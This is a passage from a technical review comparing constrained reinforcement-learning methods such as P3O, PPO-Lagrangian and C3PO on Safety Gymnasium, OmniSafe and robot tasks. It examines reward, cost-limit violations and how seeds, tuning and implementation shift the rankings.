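On AntCircle, P3O's interval comes close to overlapping with PPO-Lagrangian's and does overlap with FOCOPS's. PPO-Lagrangian used only 55% of its cost limit, so its multiplier was probably too high for much of the run, and a better-tuned one might have earned more reward. Zhang and colleagues would see this as evidence for P3O, since they argue that multipliers are hard to tune. But the result doesn't show that P3O would beat a well-tuned PPO-Lagrangian.

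The reward gap on PointGather is clearer. Under a strict reading of the limit, though, PPO-Lagrangian would win, because it is the only method in the table with an average cost below 0.5. P3O exceeds the limit by 0.01, a tenth of the margin of error, which is weak evidence of a violation. The task is also a mild test of constraint handling. Each bomb subtracts 1 from the reward as well as adding 1 to the cost, so even an agent that ignores the limit has a reason to avoid bombs.

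### Eight tasks with one default coefficient

Milosevic and colleagues compared C3PO with seven other algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. They used five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25, and measured cost at the end of training. They ran P3O with the settings that Zhang and colleagues recommend, and C3PO with $\kappa = 30$ and a linear schedule. Each cell below gives reward, then cost, and a dagger marks an average cost above the limit.

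| Task | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,122 at 21.2 | 3,210 at 28.9† | 3,205 at 26.2† | 3,043 at 15.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,020 at 27.0† | 3,033 at 23.2 | 3,036 at 26.5† | 2,458 at 13.3 |
| Humanoid | 5,492 at 4.2 | 5,814 at 12.7 | 5,877 at 20.3 | 5,389 at 1.2 |
| Hopper | 1,633 at 14.6 | 240 at 38.8† | 1,657 at 18.6 | 1,674 at 9.9 |
| CarButton | 0.2 at 40.9† | 0.3 at 39.2† | −1.2 at 23.8 | 2.3 at 53.4† |
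| PointGoal | 5.7 at 17.1 | 9.4 at 22.5 | 6.1 at 21.8 | 23.8 at 37.9† |
| RacecarCircle | 0.9 at 13.1 | 30.9 at 31.7† | 8.1 at 33.3† | 25.9 at 5.0 |
| PointPush | 0.7 at 14.1 | 0.6 at 18.2 | 1.0 at 22.8 | 4.5 at 20.2 |

P3O met the limit on six tasks, PID control on five and PPO-Lagrangian on four. On Ant, P3O had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit.

The first four tasks involve running under a speed limit, and most methods that stay within it earn similar rewards, so these tasks don't distinguish the methods well. The main exception is PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, which earned little reward and still exceeded the limit.

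P3O did poorly on the other four tasks. On PointGoal, it earned a reward of 5.7 at a cost of 17.1, while C-TRPO, the trust-region method that C3PO builds on, earned 19.3 at a cost of 23.3. P3O's lower cost explains only part of this gap. An agent that followed C-TRPO's policy in 73% of episodes and stood still in the rest would match P3O's average cost and earn about 14, more than twice P3O's reward, since standing still should earn and cost about nothing. On RacecarCircle, P3O earned 0.9, while C3PO earned 25.9 at a lower cost.

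So on these two tasks, P3O found policies with low reward for the cost they incurred. A large coefficient could have caused this by making the agent reduce its cost before it had learned the task. The hinge alone can't explain the result, because C3PO has one too. C3PO differs from P3O in its schedule for $\kappa$ and in the position of its hinge, and either difference could have helped. Running P3O with C3PO's schedule would separate their effects, but Milosevic and colleagues don't report such a run.

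C3PO exceeded the limit on CarButton and PointGoal, where its costs were 53.4 and 37.9. The spread on PointGoal was only ±1.7, so a single bad run probably doesn't explain the result there. P3O earned more reward than C3PO on three of the four running tasks, although it was slightly over the limit on one of them, and had a lower cost on three of the other four tasks. Milosevic and colleagues' claim that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the limits therefore doesn't hold task by task.

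The PointPush results are hard to interpret because unconstrained PPO earned a reward of only 0.9, far less than C3PO's 4.5. Adding a constraint can't raise the best attainable reward, so PPO must have stopped well short of the best policy. The low scores of most constrained methods on this task probably have the same cause.

### A larger comparison in OmniSafe

*CSPO* compares twelve algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with five seeds, 10 million steps and a limit of 25. All run in the OmniSafe library, and P3O uses $\kappa = 20$ on every task. The scores are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) over the last 100 of 500 training epochs.

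On Hopper, P3O had an average return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4, and PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 607 at a cost of 22.6. The order is the same as in the 2025 study, but the confidence intervals for return are wide (±246 and ±475) and overlap. PID control had a return of 1,579 at a cost of 21.4, and EPO, which replaces P3O's linear penalty with a mixed one, had a return of 1,340 at a cost of 12.1. The paper's own algorithm had the highest return, 1,692, and the lowest cost, 7.1.

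On each of the four navigation tasks, that algorithm earned the most reward of the methods that met the cost limit, though sometimes by a small margin. On PointGoal it earned 23.8 ± 0.8, compared with 23.1 ± 0.4 for APPO and 21.8 ± 2.4 for PPO-Lagrangian, and all three met the limit. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earned more than the paper's algorithm (27.7 versus 27.1), but its cost of 26.8 exceeded the limit. On HalfCheetah, the paper's algorithm earned 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

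The study also measures how many epochs a method takes to get back below the limit after a violation. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian took an average of 14.0 epochs, PID control 8.9, the paper's algorithm 5.2 and APPO 4.6. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1, APPO 4.1 and the paper's algorithm 3.1. These results support the theory that a plain multiplier lags behind the cost, and that adding a term that responds to the current violation shortens the delay. P3O's hinge also responds immediately, so P3O should recover quickly too, but the table of recovery times covers only methods with multipliers.

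### Robot tasks with a normalized P3O

Ding and colleagues tested the normalized version of P3O, which puts the cost advantages and the hinge's offset on the same scale. Their four simulated tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a double pendulum, reaching with a Franka robot arm, and walking with a four-legged robot. The table gives average violation rates over the last 100 training iterations as multiples of the allowed rate.

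| Task and constraints | PPO reward | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, rates | P3O: reward, rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (velocity) | 596.4 | 597.4; 0.93 | 595.1; 1.1 |
| Double pendulum (position, velocity) | 577.3 | 575.3; 0.48, 1.1 | 563.4; 0.70, 1.0 |
| Franka arm (joint velocity, hand velocity) | 18.5 | 18.7; 0.44, 0.52 | 33.3; 0.03, 0.04 |
| Quadruped (position, velocity, torque) | 27.2 | 27.1; 0.78, 0.76, 0.86 | 25.7; 0.17, 1.1, 0.26 |

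PPO-Lagrangian achieved higher reward than P3O on three tasks, by 0.4%, 2% and about 5%. Rewards on the cart-pole task fall in such a narrow range that they provide little evidence of which method achieves higher reward.

On the Franka arm, P3O achieved 78% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and had the lowest violation rates of any method. The reward gap of almost 15 is weaker evidence for P3O than it looks, because unconstrained PPO also reached only 18.5. No constraint prevented PPO from learning P3O's policy, so it must have learned a worse one, and PPO-Lagrangian may have learned something similar. The gap therefore reflects which runs found a good way to reach the target, and has little to do with how much the constraints reduce reward.

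Ding and colleagues call P3O overly conservative on this task because it used only 3% to 4% of the permitted violations. That caution can't have lowered its score much relative to their own method, since P3O scored 33.3, compared with 35.4 for PPO-EAL and 33.7 for PPO-EAL with momentum.

On the quadruped, P3O was well inside two limits and slightly over the third. Using a single coefficient for all three constraints could produce this pattern. In the earlier calculation with noisy cost estimates, the same $\kappa$ leaves a cost with a small multiplier far below its limit and a cost with a large multiplier close to its limit or above it. The constraints also interact, since moving more gently may reduce several kinds of violation at once. Ding and colleagues don't state P3O's coefficient, so it is unclear whether a different value would have worked better.

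Their main tables probably show one run per method. PPO-EAL's quadruped scores are identical to those of one seed in a separate five-seed test, and the ± values measure variation across the last 100 iterations. In the five-seed test, PPO-EAL's reward ranged from 27.1 to 27.5. P3O scored 1.4 lower than PPO-Lagrangian, and this gap is probably real because it is much larger than that range. PPO-EAL's lead of 0.5 over PPO-Lagrangian is less certain because it is only slightly larger than the range.

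The seed also affects which methods appear safe. In the main table, PPO-EAL without momentum met all three limits on the quadruped, but over five seeds its torque violations averaged 1.7 times the allowed rate. With momentum, the five-seed average met every limit, but two of the five runs failed.

Ding and colleagues also tested PPO-EAL on a real robot that had to fit a gear onto a shaft. It succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for unconstrained PPO. In the successful trials, the peak contact force averaged 53.4 newtons with unconstrained PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL, and 21.5 with PPO-EAL plus momentum. Both PPO-EAL averages were still above the 15-newton threshold used in training, though the constraint allowed brief violations. The hardware test didn't include P3O or PPO-Lagrangian, so it doesn't show which kind of constrained method works better on a real robot.

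### Why the rankings disagree

Two studies can report very different scores for an algorithm with the same name. Milosevic and colleagues and *CSPO* both tested PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal with a limit of 25:

| Method on PointGoal | Milosevic and colleagues | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 at 22.5 | 21.8 at 22.0 |
| PPO with PID control | 6.1 at 21.8 | 6.4 at 25.1 |
| C-TRPO | 19.3 at 23.3 | 19.3 at 24.8 |

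Two of the three methods earned almost the same reward in both studies, so the task itself is probably the same. PPO-Lagrangian's reward more than doubled, probably because of its code or settings. *CSPO* starts the multiplier at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, whereas Milosevic and colleagues took their baseline settings from the paper that introduced Safety Gymnasium. On HalfCheetah the difference is reversed, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,033 in the first study and 1,841 in the second. Reading only one of the studies could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about adaptive multipliers in general.

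APPO stayed close to the limit on most of the OmniSafe tasks, but on Ding and colleagues' cart-pole task it violated the velocity threshold 2.6 times as often as allowed, which was worse than unconstrained PPO.

P3O's results can depend on the implementation even when $\kappa$ is the same, because OmniSafe's penalty omits the factor $1-\gamma$ on the cost excess. On Hopper, P3O with its usual coefficient earned a reward of 1,633 at a cost of 14.6 in the 2025 study and 1,255 at a cost of 24.4 in OmniSafe. The studies may differ in other ways, so the missing factor may not explain the gap.

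P3O also used different shares of its cost budget in the two studies. In the 2022 study, its final cost was 92% and 102% of the two limits, and Zhang and colleagues described PPO-Lagrangian as the conservative method. In the 2025 study, P3O's final cost was below 60% of the limit on four of eight tasks and lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on six. A fixed coefficient of 20 doesn't produce a fixed level of caution, as the calculation with noisy cost estimates also suggests.

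The ranking can also depend on when a study measures cost. In *CSPO*, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost over the last 100 epochs was between 22.0 and 26.8 on eight of nine tasks. In Milosevic and colleagues' study, the method's costs at the end of training ranged from 12.7 to 39.2. An oscillating multiplier would produce this difference, as it does in the two-action example, but the settings also differed, so oscillation may not be the whole explanation. Someone who plans to use the final policy needs to know its cost, and an average over 100 epochs can hide a high final cost.

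When a cutoff is strict, small differences cause large changes in rank. On Ant, Milosevic and colleagues don't count CPO as meeting the limit because its average cost was 25.1 ± 11.3. P3O earned only 16 more reward than CPO, so the two results are practically indistinguishable. With five seeds, one unusual run can determine whether a method meets the limit. The interquartile mean reduces this problem by discarding extreme results, but it can also discard the one run in which a policy badly violated the limit.

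Unequal tuning is probably the hardest problem to correct for. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and used 20 throughout. The two later Safety Gymnasium studies kept that default, even though their tasks have very different rewards and costs, but they let the settings of their own new algorithms vary. C3PO's coefficient followed a schedule, and *CSPO*'s algorithm used one correction strength for running tasks and another for navigation.

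A fairer test would give every method the same number of tuning runs on each task. These runs could test several coefficients for P3O and several learning rates for PPO-Lagrangian. The final comparison would then need new seeds, because choosing the best of several noisy runs makes any method look better than it is.
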